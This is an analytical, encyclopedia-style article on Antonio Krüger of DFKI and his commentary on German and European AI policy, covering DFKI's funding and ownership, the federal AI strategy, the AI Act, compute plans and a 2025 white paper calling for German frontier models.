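# Antonio Krüger on German AI policy and Germany's competitive position

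## Krüger's role at DFKI and the federal AI strategy, 2018 to 2020

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist who has been a professor at Saarland University since 2009 and head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) since November 2019. DFKI, a non-profit company that began work in 1988, is mostly publicly funded, although most of its owners are companies. The federal government adopted its first national AI strategy in November 2018, a year before Krüger took over. He has since commented regularly on federal AI policy, including funding, the supply of researchers, the transfer of results into companies, computing power, and Germany's distance from the United States and China. He also represents Germany on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems that the British government started in 2023. The federal government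 appointed him, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Krüger was born in 1967, studied computer science and economics at Saarland University and received his doctorate there in 1999. He ran the Institute for Geoinformatics at Münster University from 2006 to 2009, according to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). His field is human-machine interaction, particularly assistance systems that adapt to their users. He brought industry experience to the job, having directed DFKI's Innovative Retail Laboratory until 2018 and co-founded Eyeled, a Saarbrücken company that develops mobile information systems. DFKI's official profile, *Antonio Krüger*, does not list training large language models among his research fields, although some of his later recommendations concern it. The profile does list a seat in the senate of acatech, the German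 academy of engineering, and the chair of an advisory committee to Japan's national institute for communications technology.

Wolfgang Wahlster, who had led DFKI for many years, handed over to Jana Koehler on 1 February 2019 (DFKI, 2019). Nine months later, Koehler and the supervisory board agreed to end her appointment, and on 7 November the board chose Krüger, an internal candidate, to succeed her. Koehler said in DFKI's statement that the post had left her too little time for her own scientific work (DFKI, 2019). She stayed to lead a research department, and Wahlster stayed as an adviser to the management.

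### DFKI's money and owners

DFKI has sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, with smaller units in Berlin, Lübeck and Trier. It has 29 research areas, according to *How AI orients to the real world*, a 2026 issue of its magazine. The company's task is to connect university research with industry. It does this through joint projects and what it calls "technology transfer through people" (translated), in which researchers qualify at DFKI and then leave for management jobs in companies, university chairs or start-ups.

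DFKI gets no basic funding, meaning yearly state money that isn't tied to a project, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It applies for grants one project at a time. Many of these grants cover only part of a project's cost, and DFKI pays the rest from its margins on company contracts. Industry income therefore matters more than its size suggests, because it helps DFKI to accept public money at all.

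DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023) splits income by source, which the accounts for 2025 do not. The table gives the amounts in millions of euros and as shares of the year's total order volume.

| Source | 2020 | 2021 | Share in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal project grants | 38.0 | 48.3 | 63% |
| Project grants from the German states | 7.7 | 10.4 | 14% |
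| EU projects | 6.2 | 7.6 | 10% |
| Industry | 8.9 | 7.5 | 10% |
| Basic funding | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total order volume | 64.6 | 76.4 | |

The four sources make up about 97% of the 2021 volume. Federal money grew by 27% in one year, while industry money fell by more than 15%, a drop management attributed to the pandemic.

More recent figures also support this, though the comparison is rough because grants and output follow different accounting rules. The public grants that DFKI declared for 2025 add up to about 71 million euros, roughly three quarters of the 93.8 million in total output reported in its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The federal research ministry gave 25.5 million. The economics ministry gave 9.1 million, down from 13.6 million in the previous year's register entry (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Over the same year the states raised their grants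 from about 13 to about 18 million, offsetting most of the federal decline.

Public bodies pay for most of DFKI, then, but they own very little of it. At the end of 2021 they accounted for three of its 33 shareholders. The corporate owners include, on a list that DFKI printed some time after November 2022:

- from the car, aircraft and machinery industries: Airbus, BMW, Bosch, Claas, Daimler, Harting and John Deere;
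- from software, chips and telecommunications: Cerence, Deutsche Telekom, Empolis, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, SAP and Software AG;
- from other sectors: Accenture, Bilfinger, Deutsche Börse, Deutsche Messe, Munich Re, Ricoh, Rosen, Sartorius and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl.

Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia are both DFKI shareholders, which matters because Krüger later praised projects in which the two companies take part. Both have a seat on the current supervisory board, according to DFKI's membership list. Telekom's representative, Ferri Abolhassan, was elected chairman of the board in November 2022 (DFKI, 2022), and a manager from Sartorius holds the chair today. When Nvidia bought its share, DFKI described the purchase as continuing a long cooperation on machine learning.

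The stakes are small. In 2021 each of the 33 shareholders held one share with a face value of 52,000 euros, and the management proposed to put all of that year's profit into reserves. Shareholders gain a voice on the board and closeness to the research. Some also buy research from DFKI, at market terms according to the accounts, and some give it money. Intel donated more than 330,000 euros for basic research in 2025, and Google more than 250,000 in 2024. When Krüger praises a Telekom or Nvidia project, he is praising a part-owner of his own institute, though none of this shows that a shareholder has influenced anything he said.

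DFKI is tied more closely to the federal government. The research ministry is its largest funder, supervises it on the government's behalf and sits on its board. This gives the ministries considerable power over DFKI, which they used before Krüger took charge. After the Federal Court of Auditors reported on the research ministry's grant practice in May 2017, first that ministry and then the economics ministry imposed a moratorium on funding for DFKI. They wanted proof that it obeyed a rule that institutes dependent on grants may not pay their staff better than comparable public employees. The ministries lifted the moratorium provisionally in early 2018 and gave DFKI until 30 November of that year to deliver the proof. DFKI met the deadline, which fell fifteen days after the cabinet adopted the AI strategy. In the accounts for 2021, which Krüger signed, the management still said the pay rule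 made it harder to hire and keep people. DFKI thus shares the difficulty in attracting AI talent that he describes for Germany as a whole.

Krüger speaks both as an expert and as the head of an institute that benefits from the policy he judges. He acknowledged in 2021 that DFKI benefits from the federal strategy. In the lobby register, DFKI names him among seven people who represent its interests to parliament and government, though it reports spending no more than 20,000 euros a year on this and lists no bill that it is trying to change. Its 2021 accounts state that it wants to help design funding programmes.

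His January 2025 comment on the AI Safety Report is a small example of how the two roles overlap. He argued that German and European AI strategy had to include more investment in "safety-relevant technologies" (translated) and that governments should not try to contain risks through regulation alone. The same press release also described DFKI's own work in that field, including a research centre for trusted AI and a certification project. The advice may well be right, and many researchers with no stake in DFKI would agree with it. But his authority alone is weak support for a proposal that would bring his institute money, so it needs independent evidence.

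### The federal strategy and its update

Germany was one of the first countries with a national AI strategy, which the cabinet adopted on 15 November 2018. According to a later OECD review of AI in Germany, the government wanted to secure the country's competitiveness and make Germany and Europe leading locations for AI. It wanted developers and users to act responsibly and for the common good. It also wanted to anchor AI in society, ethically and legally, through a broad public debate. The research, economics and labour ministries shared the work.

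Two years later, Germany's federal government described the country's starting position as good in AI research but poor in AI use (Bundesregierung, 2020). Germany ranked fifth in the world by number of AI publications, but only about 6% of the companies in a survey for the economics ministry used AI. Among those that did, 30% had vacancies for AI specialists in 2019, and 43% of these posts stayed empty. More AI researchers with doctorates were leaving the country than arriving.

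The Bundestag was studying the same questions in parallel through its Enquete Commission on AI, a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts that included Krüger. Its task was to examine how AI affects daily life, the economy and the future of work, and to identify where the state needed to act. The commission delivered its final report with recommendations in October 2020, and the Bundestag concluded its debate on the report on 5 November. The government then stated that it had taken up ideas from the commission in every field of its own strategy, without specifying which ideas. Krüger's DFKI profile lists his membership but no position he took there. A commission's joint recommendations are poor evidence of what any single member thought, so they do not count here as his own statements on research, talent or transfer.

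The federal government updated its AI strategy in December 2020. The update's main funding had been decided in June, when the governing coalition raised planned AI spending up to 2025 from three to five billion euros as part of its pandemic stimulus package. The government was still planning how to divide the additional two billion when the update appeared. The update grouped its measures under five headings: people, research, transfer and application, regulation, and society. The first three are the most relevant to what Krüger later discussed.

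The government renewed its promise to support 100 new AI professorships, some for established scientists from abroad, and planned to press the states to pay professors more. It also promised to expand the national supercomputers faster to exascale, meaning a billion billion calculations per second, and explicitly included AI's needs in the planning. To bring research into companies, it relied on advice for small and medium-sized firms, better conditions for start-ups and "application hubs" that would link research centres with firms in their region. The stated aims did not include building a German competitor to the large American models, which is unsurprising because the document was written two years before ChatGPT.

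The six AI competence centres were the main instrument in research. Five were at universities, in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/St. Augustin, Munich and Tübingen, and the sixth was DFKI. The government intended to combine them with the new hubs into a network of at least twelve. Together with the states, it would make funding permanent for the five university centres if they passed a scientific evaluation, while DFKI, the oldest of the six, continued to apply for project funding.

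Because of this difference, federal AI spending does not always benefit DFKI. Its management report for 2021 lists the ministry's new competence centre for AI among the business risks, as a competitor that could take market share. DFKI has no basic funding, so it gains when the government announces new project money but can lose when the government gives its rivals a secure budget. Krüger's interest therefore depends on the kind of AI spending, not only on the total.

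DFKI's financial volume rose from 56.6 million euros in 2019 to an estimated 82.8 million in 2022, and its workforce grew by about 22% in 2021 alone. This growth coincided with an increase in federal AI funding, but that does not prove the strategy funded it. DFKI also opened new sites with state money, for example in Lübeck, and its accounts do not separate grants under the strategy from other federal grants.

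The OECD's account of the strategy's budget gives the planned sums but no total for what the ministries spent. The figures of three and five billion are therefore what the government intended to spend, and any comparison with other countries based on them uses planned rather than actual German spending.

The OECD reported more on results. The three ministries had commissioned it to compare Germany with other countries while they reviewed the strategy themselves in 2023 and 2024, so its review is external but not fully independent. The OECD confirmed Germany's strength in research and found that German scientists had solid computing capacity, better than in most of Europe, although nobody had yet assessed how widely they could use it. But industry was adopting AI more slowly than in the leading European countries, and manufacturing, on which the economy depends, was adopting it more slowly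 than other German sectors. Start-ups lacked venture capital. Employers complained of a shortage of AI skills, but its extent was largely unknown because national skills analyses did not cover AI specifically.

The OECD also criticised the government itself, because each ministry ran its AI projects by its own rules, nobody coordinated them, and the Chancellery gave too little leadership. A bigger research budget would not fix these faults, and they were still at issue when a new federal government drew up its High-Tech Agenda in 2025. The OECD advised Germany to use the size of the European Union to keep pace with the United States and China, which no German programme could match alone.

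## 2021 to 2024: praise for German funding, criticism of Europe's missing effort

On 17 March 2021, three months after the government updated its AI strategy, Krüger told journalists at an online briefing what he thought the strategy lacked. He spoke alongside two other professors, Matthias Bethge, who directs the Tübingen AI Center and co-founded ELLIS, the European network for machine learning, and Kristian Kersting, who heads machine learning research at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The three agreed on so much that it is easy to credit Krüger with the others' demands, but the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), identifies each speaker.

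Krüger began by praising German AI funding, which he called "certainly top" (translated) by European standards. He said colleagues in other countries ran into limits that German researchers did not face. But he found the European side "clearly missing" (translated). His main example was the lack of support for ELLIS and for CLAIRE, the wider network of European AI laboratories. Researchers had set up both networks themselves and had received only indirect help for them, with no official funding. He wanted a direct commitment. He had a stake in both networks, since DFKI had co-founded CLAIRE and he was involved in ELLIS.

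The moderator asked whether ELLIS and CLAIRE were rivals. Krüger thought the two networks complemented each other, because ELLIS promotes top research in machine learning and CLAIRE covers the breadth of AI. He expected powerful AI systems to combine machine learning with many other components, so he thought Europe would need both kinds of research.

He was harsher about cooperation with France. The two governments had promised to work more closely together in the 2019 Aachen Treaty, and he called the result for AI "very, very meagre" (translated). He said that good people and good ideas were available, so the reasons were presumably political, but he did not specify them. DFKI and the French computer science institute Inria later founded a joint AI centre.

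### Talent and top institutions

Kersting had told the journalists that German minds lead AI research worldwide. Krüger agreed that German researchers are very good, but said that many of them work in Silicon Valley and some in Asia. He named broad university education as one reason Germany stood so well, and warned against neglecting it. He thought Europe lacked an ecosystem in which these researchers would want to work. In his view, only a focus on excellence would attract them, and creating the ecosystem would require a joint European effort, because single countries could at best go a little way ahead.

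When the moderator asked what he wanted from the EU's forthcoming investment plan for AI, Krüger said Europe needed an alliance of a few top institutions that would attract the best people in the world. It needed "perhaps no CERN" (translated), meaning no single central laboratory like the one for particle physics near Geneva. He thought spreading grants across Europe "with the watering can" (translated) was a bad idea. Kersting was more open to a CERN for AI, whether in one place or several, and Krüger later came to support one.

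Krüger did not say how many institutions he had in mind or who would choose them, and DFKI would have been an obvious candidate. He also gave no figures for the researchers who had left, but the federal government found in 2020 that more AI researchers with doctorates were leaving than arriving, which supports him. It is less clear that strong institutes would bring them back. Germany has fallen behind in a 2023 OECD comparison of how attractive countries are to skilled people, and the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) cites slow digitalisation and visa obstacles among the reasons. The comparison is not specific to AI, but a top institute cannot do much about either problem.

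Part of the talent shortage was at DFKI itself. Krüger called it "embarrassing" (translated) that the institute's directorate included only two women. He thought schools had already entrenched gender stereotypes before students reached university, but he accepted that research institutes could do more for women during and after their doctorates.

The government did put more money into institutions. Since July 2022, the five university competence centres have shared up to 50 million euros a year in permanent federal funding, about ten million each on average, and DFKI has received up to 11 million a year in project money, according to DFKI (2025). The money is more reliable than before, but it is national and goes to six places, whereas Krüger had asked for a European effort concentrated on a few.

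### Transfer and computing power

A journalist asked Krüger how much private money AI research needs and whether there is a realistic alternative to Big Tech funding. Krüger thought close links between universities, institutes and companies mattered more than the source of the money. He said results have to move quickly from basic research into use, which happens through spin-offs and people who take their ideas to a new employer. He saw little difference here between large technology companies, the Mittelstand and start-ups. He said Germany had a fairly good mix of public and industrial funding but still had deficits, which he did not describe.

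As he pointed out, this is DFKI's own model, and it barely addresses the dependence that worried the journalist. Industry provided only about a tenth of DFKI's income that year, so he was not speaking from experience of relying on it. Kersting gave a better reason for transfer through people. He said a company's tasks keep changing and often require new models, so a finished product is not enough. Bethge cited OpenAI and DeepMind as examples. He said both had found new ways of combining curiosity-driven research with engineering, and Germany still had nothing like them.

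Kersting also argued that Germany should be able to rebuild GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, because the engineering experience would help with every other problem. He complained that a request for 30 million euros for computing infrastructure had been turned down while the state spent millions on quantum computers.

Krüger fully agreed and said Germany had to catch up on infrastructure, but added that the machines had to be in the right hands. He said Germans tended to push the issue into the "HPC corner" (translated), meaning high-performance computing, and to point out that the country already had computing centres. But AI required a different way of thinking about problems, which buying hardware would not provide. People who understood AI had to run the work, as they did in the successful countries. He thought this view was slowly gaining ground against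 "forces of inertia" (translated).

The advice is plausible, but he gave no example of a German computing centre that had served AI researchers badly. Hardware also remained a problem. In October 2026 the government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more AI chips to Germany. The researchers quoted by the Science Media Center thought the partnership was sensible, but no substitute for European hardware and software (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*).

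### The "workbench" and the value of data protection

Five months after the briefing, Krüger described the economic stakes in *Ahead in basic research* (Lüber, 2021), an interview for deutschland.de, a website that presents Germany to readers abroad. He expected almost every manufacturing process to depend on AI. In the car industry, he expected the software that controls an engine to matter more than the engineering of the engine itself. A country that fell behind in software could keep producing, but it would lose the profitable part of the work and become "a workbench for products and services developed elsewhere".

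He was otherwise optimistic. He said Germany could "easily keep up" with the United States, China and Canada in basic research, and that its many medium-sized companies gave it good prospects in industrial AI. He thought the Technical University of Munich, the Cyber Valley research cluster around Stuttgart and Tübingen, and DFKI could now keep up in the competition for talent, too. In March he had stressed how many good researchers work abroad. The two accounts are compatible, but the one he gave foreign readers was clearly more flattering to Germany.

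According to the Forschungsgipfel (2024) summary of an expert forum in February 2024, participants also thought that Germany could keep up scientifically. They were less confident about other areas, and most of the statistics were unfavourable.

Krüger also told deutschland.de that Germany's data protection rules, "supposedly so detrimental to innovation", could become a competitive advantage. He argued that the more complex AI systems are, the more people need to trust them, and that trust requires good data protection. In November 2020, he had said in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021) that large internet companies had also adopted much of the EU's data protection regulation in Africa and South America, because one strict standard is cheaper for them than a different one for each market. He therefore thought clear European rules on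 AI could become a blueprint for the world.

These two arguments do not fit together well. If American companies apply European standards everywhere, the rules gain influence, but European suppliers can no longer stand out by meeting them. The argument from trust also depends on customers choosing products because they protect their data. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, Germany had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other European country, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT*. German companies were more hesitant and mostly still experimenting. Krüger's claim may therefore hold for industrial customers with secrets to protect, but the behaviour of private users gives it little support.

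Politicians still disagree about the European rules. Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for internal affairs, defended them in April 2026 as guardrails that create trust (Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026)). In September the German state secretary Thomas Jarzombek warned that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind the United States and China (Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026)).

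### What he wanted from the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Krüger (2022) wrote in *KI-Standort Deutschland* that the act was really good news as long as it forced developers to be more transparent, but that it would be a "real disaster" (translated) for Europe's knowledge economy if it left too little room for innovation.

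He became more specific in an interview in Table.Media's *Table.Briefing* on 23 August 2022. He still supported the project, arguing that regulation could steer the market away from surveillance and social scoring and that sorting applications by risk had worked for medical devices. But he wanted to "scrap the whole AI systematics", the attempt to define which techniques count as AI. He said lawmakers should decide which values they want to protect and then ask what a system does, for example whether it restricts people's autonomy or interferes with their personal rights.

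Krüger feared that a list of techniques would encourage companies to use something not on it and discourage developers from using promising techniques that were. He gave the example of a safety-critical system that makes its decisions by rolling dice, which contains no AI but which everyone would want regulated.

He also asked for more leeway for small companies, because only large ones can afford big legal departments. And he wanted systems that only assist a person who keeps control, which are his own field of research, to be treated more mildly than systems that act on their own.

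The interviewer objected that legal experts found the definitions too vague, while Krüger found them too narrow. That autumn, some in industry considered them too broad and a threat to open-source software and research, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Regulation in Europe*. No wording could have satisfied all of these critics, which supports his proposal to have no definition. But a law without one would also apply to conventional software in every risky field. Krüger's dice example shows that he accepted this, but it would have subjected more small companies to the law he wanted to spare them from. The EU eventually kept a definition and dropped the list of techniques.

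He complained that the draft did too little for innovation, though it already had a section on supporting it, with help for small companies and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out systems under supervision (Ivanova (2023)). The final law has such provisions too, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites them as evidence that the Act enables innovation. In September 2023, while the law was still a draft, a group of leading German experts called it hostile to innovation and asked for fairer chances for small and medium-sized firms (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)).

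Krüger seemed more content by the time the European Parliament was debating the law. He told Diplomatisches Magazin in *The AI companion* that many of DFKI's recommendations had been considered, but he didn't identify any. He had also become less sure that Europe could set the rules alone. In 2020 he had expected the size of the European market to spread them, but in April 2023 he argued that the EU had to get at least the United States on board, and "possibly even China" (Table.Media's *DFKI CEO* (2023)).

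### "On the right track"

Krüger set out his view of German AI policy on 14 December 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He did so on the blog of the SPD Economic Forum, a business association close to the party that then led the federal government. DFKI published the English version, Krüger (2024), in *Making Germany AI-proof in the years to come*.

Krüger wrote that Germany needed "All of AI" because nobody yet knew which AI solutions would be necessary. The six competence centres covered the whole field, which he considered a unique selling point. He saw the best opportunities in combining data-based AI with knowledge-based AI and robotics, and in systems whose reliability can be guaranteed. He argued that Germany should not pursue only the approaches "currently very prominent in the media". The article does not mention ChatGPT or language models, but readers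 in December 2023 would almost certainly have taken the phrase to mean them.

He also asked for ambitious "big-bet" or "moonshot" projects, in which large groups of partners from science and industry would work together for years with public support. In 2021, by contrast, he had mainly wanted money for European networks and institutions. CLAIRE, ELLIS and the complaint about missing European funding do not appear in the article. He conceded that Germany had to make much better use of its research, but he judged that it was "on the right track" and could build on its existing strategies.

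Less than eleven weeks later, the government's own advisers, the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, gave a much worse assessment. After comparing scientific publications and patents, they concluded that China and the United States dominated AI development while Germany and the EU were falling behind. Stifterverband's *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) reports that the commission also found that neither Germany nor the EU was leading in large language models, and that Germany lacked the computing capacity to train and use AI models. The finding on publications also makes Krüger's "easily keep up" from 2021 look too confident.

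The commission's survey of companies is more awkward for him. He had told the Diplomatisches Magazin that Germany was no match for the big American platforms and was a "champion" in industrial AI, but the survey found that only 10% of manufacturing companies used AI in 2023 and just 6% considered themselves highly competitive in it. The survey did not compare countries, and a few excellent machine builders could still lead the world.

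German research contributed the image generator Stable Diffusion to the generative AI boom, as Plattform Lernende Systeme noted in a white paper, although American and Chinese companies were leading with ever larger models. DFKI was a partner in OpenGPT-X, a project to build a large language model for Europe (DFKI's *Kick-off for OpenGPT-X*). Krüger therefore knew the technology and had colleagues working on it when he advised against following the headlines.

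The gap was still large. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted 61 notable AI models from the United States in 2023 and 21 from the EU. For 2024 it counted 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe (*AI Index Report 2025*, 2025). All three were French, according to *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025). These counts depend on what the compilers consider notable, but no plausible criteria would put Germany near the top.

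Krüger's case for breadth was reasonable as insurance against betting on the wrong technology, but he did not discuss how it limited the money available for any one project. Stanford HAI estimated that the computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost 78 million dollars, more than the five university centres together receive from the federal government in a year. A country that divides such sums among many lines of research needs additional money to train a model of that size. The moonshot projects might have been a way to do this, but Krüger did not propose a language model as one of them.

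## 2025: the call for German frontier models and a national AI agency

Krüger became more impatient in 2025. He called for Germany to expand its AI projects faster and considered AI especially effective in Saarland's public administration, according to an undated Saarland University notice, probably from early that year. On 3 May he told BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster, that AI could create great value "for us here in Europe" (translated; Saarland University, 2025). At GITEX Europe, a technology fair in Berlin, he called for more investment in technological sovereignty. He also argued that companies offering trustworthy AI would benefit from regulatory certainty and growing demand abroad, according to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*.

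In September 2025, Krüger told the broadcaster ZDF that Europe had a window of one to one and a half years. According to Saarland University's summary of his view (2025), there was little time to catch up with the United States, but still a chance. Counted from the university's notice of 11 September, the window closes between September 2026 and March 2027.

Less than three weeks after the notice, Krüger signed a plan that runs past this window, with the first new regional computing centres scheduled for the end of 2027 and the first very large one for the end of 2028. The notice and the plan are compatible only if he meant that Germany had to make its decisions within the window and could build later.

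### The argument from dependence

*Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a white paper dated 30 September 2025, calls for a national AI infrastructure. Krüger signed it with six others: Carsten Binnig, Jan Peters and Kristian Kersting, who work in Darmstadt and also for DFKI; Thomas Lippert, a supercomputing specialist; and the cybersecurity researchers Haya Schulmann and Michael Waidner. Schulmann and Waidner had published parts of the text a month earlier in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Krüger was willing to support the paper's ideas, but it does not show which of them were his.

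The paper opens by noting that Germany and Europe never became leaders in information technology and still complain about the resulting dependence. It argues that AI offers a second chance because the technology is young enough for Germany to join the leading group by 2030.

To do so, Germany would have to develop frontier models. Most modern AI applications build on foundation models, which providers train on vast amounts of data and customers then adapt. The authors write that whoever controls the largest models and their initial training sets the rules of the digital world. They mean models for video, audio and robots as well as language.

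They see several dangers in relying on American and Chinese suppliers. A supplier could raise its prices, restrict access or change the interfaces that customers' software needs. A model that reflects another country's legal culture could distort decisions about welfare payments, and a medical system trained on a different population could misdiagnose German patients. A hostile state could use foreign systems in schools and public offices to deepen social divisions. Owning the model would not be enough, because whoever runs the computers could still cut off the service or copy the data.

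The authors argue that law alone cannot remove the risks. They consider the possible reply that the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act already protect Europeans and give European suppliers an advantage, but answer that similar measures in other areas of information technology had hardly any effect on the world market or on the success of European companies.

A German frontier model would help with some of these dangers more than others. A hospital worried about misdiagnosis could adapt a foreign model with data from German patients. A German monopolist could raise prices just as an American one could, so buyers need a choice of suppliers more than they need a German supplier. The case for a German model is stronger on access, since a foreign government can cut off a service it controls. But the authors concede that the processors also come mainly from the United States, so a German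 model on German premises would still depend on American hardware.

They may also have understated how far Germany had to go. They compare Luminous Supreme, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, with Meta's Llama 3, which has up to 405 billion parameters, and GPT-4, which has an estimated 1.76 trillion. But by September 2025 OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-5.

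### Six demands and a new agency

The authors want the government to do six things:

1. Pay for the infrastructure together with industry, in stages over three to five years and within a larger European network. European chip programmes should concentrate on AI hardware.
2. Open up German and European data for training, with a "pragmatic" (translated) approach to data protection and copyright, secure data spaces and fair terms for those who supply the data.
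3. Connect the infrastructure closely to research, train many more AI specialists and teach relevant AI skills in every degree and vocational course.
4. Protect the data centres and models from the start against espionage, sabotage, hidden backdoors and extortion.
5. Set common technical standards early, so that the federal government and the states do not buy incompatible systems. The authors' warning example is the 16 separate school platforms of the German states.
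6. Create an organisation that can carry all this out.

They propose that the chancellery take charge of AI policy, advised by a national AI council of scientists and representatives of industry, the federal government and the states. A new German AI Agency would carry out the strategy, with the council as its supervisory board. The agency would have a secure budget for several years and unusual freedom in planning, purchasing and pay. They argue that development cycles for models last only 12 to 18 months, which is too short for long negotiations between ministries and state governments.

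The OECD had made the same criticism of the government, which supports the authors' diagnosis. But their remedy risks conflicts of interest, because researchers would lead the council that supervises the agency, and some of them would probably work at institutes that use its computers or receive its money. The authors name DFKI among the existing strengths of German research and want the government to stabilise successful centres. According to DFKI, Krüger chaired the scientific committee of the AI competence centres in 2025, which gave him an additional interest, because the authors want the government to consult those centres closely on its research strategy.

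### What the plan would cost

The EU expects each AI gigafactory to have at least 100,000 specialised processors. Binnig and colleagues want at least two in Germany by 2030 and put the cost at three to five billion euros each, or six to ten billion for two. They also want at least ten regional centres but do not give a cost for them. A supercomputer planned near Munich with an estimated 4,400 processors will cost 250 million euros, so ten centres of that size would add about 2.5 billion. Electricity, the main running cost, is extra. Binnig and colleagues estimate that training one large model costs between 30 million and several hundred million euros.

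These sums are large for German AI policy, whose federal strategy had planned five billion euros in total up to 2025, but they look small next to the needs that Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) had calculated nine days earlier in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*. Philip Fox and Daniel Privitera work at the research organisation KIRA, and Monika Schnitzer chairs the German Council of Economic Experts. They found that Germany had less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in units of one Nvidia H100 processor, and described three strategies for the end of 2028.

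| Strategy | H100 equivalents | Share of world capacity | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.4% | low tens of billions of euros |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 1.5% | mid tens of billions |
| Use AI in all areas and train frontier models | 6 million | 2.7% | low hundreds of billions |

The white paper shares the third strategy's aim but provides for far less hardware. Two gigafactories would hold 200,000 processors, which would supply about 3% of the six million H100 equivalents if they were H100s. The share would be about 8% with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and 20% with their successor, Rubin, by the conversion rates that Fox and colleagues use. The processors would also be split between two sites, whereas the KIRA report envisages about three million H100 equivalents in a single training cluster.

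The KIRA figures are estimates, and more efficient training could lower them. Hopes for cheaper training rose in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American leaders and said the final training run of its underlying model had cost only 5.6 million dollars. But Fox and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out processors, electricity and salaries, and they expect future frontier models to require billions. The white paper's estimate for training one model may have been fair for 2025 but too low for a model meant to compete in 2030.

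Björn Ommer, who researches image-generating AI in Munich, raised a related objection in Glauner and colleagues. He said that frontier language models require far more resources than models for other kinds of data, and that running and securing them adds ongoing costs on top of training. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, wanted Germany to concentrate on efficient models and industrial applications. He thought capital and entrepreneurship were scarcer than computing power.

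In February 2026, the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI) recommended that the EU provide 10 to 15% of the world's computing power within five years (*Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen*, 2026). At the world capacity that the KIRA report implies for 2028, about 220 million H100 equivalents, the EU's share would be 22 to 33 million. Germany produces roughly a quarter of the EU's economic output, and the same proportion of that computing capacity would be 5.5 to 8 million, close to KIRA's most ambitious strategy.

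The commission differed from the white paper mainly on who should build AI models. It wanted private companies to lead, with better conditions for investment and public money in a supporting role. It supported an open-source European foundation model that companies would develop together with public funding, with the EU and its member states committed as long-term customers. The proposals overlap, since Binnig and colleagues also want European partners and private co-financing, but the commission's does not require a German AI agency. The commission thanked Krüger, among many other experts, in EFI's *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026), with the usual note that the report's conclusions were not necessarily theirs.

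### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, less than nine months after the white paper, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal showed American customers and foreign governments how quickly they could lose access to a frontier model. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

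This supports the authors' warning about access, although they had written mostly about suppliers and here a government intervened. It also weakens the idea that German customers could protect themselves by contracting with two American companies, since the same government can restrict both. The damage in Germany was probably modest, because the interruption lasted 19 days and most German companies had still been experimenting with AI a few months earlier. A longer withdrawal would do more damage once factories and public offices relied on such models.

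The withdrawal supports the white paper's demand for infrastructure better than its demand for German frontier models. To keep working during a withdrawal, a company needs a good model that it can run itself. An open model that it has already downloaded would do, even if it is not among the best in the world. The company also needs computers in Europe. The United States could restrict sales of new processors too, but as the KIRA report notes, a country has much more control over chips that it has already imported and installed.

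### What the government did with the proposals

The white paper gave dates for its proposals, and five of them fall in 2026. The best document to check them against is the *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie-Roadmap* (May 2026), which the federal government and the states drew up under the Hightech Agenda Deutschland.

| Proposal | Due | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and education strategy | early 2026 | The May roadmap covers much of the research part |
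| Public-private partnership for gigafactories | mid-2026 | Several German bidders compete with each other |
| AI data alliance | mid-2026 | The roadmap plans larger data ecosystems by 2030 |
| National AI council | end of 2026 | Not among the roadmap's milestones |
| National AI strategy with a plan for carrying it out | end of 2026 | The roadmap has goals and dates, but federal measures depend on the budget |

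The government adopted the central aim in a looser form. It wants Europe to have at least three frontier AI laboratories by 2028. By 2030, it wants one of the next leading "models, systems or tools" (translated) to be developed in Germany, or elsewhere in Europe with German participation. A successful software tool from Paris with a German partner could satisfy this wording. The government also plans to provide access to a powerful foundation model in 2027 and to at least quadruple the country's capacity for AI and high-performance computing by 2030.

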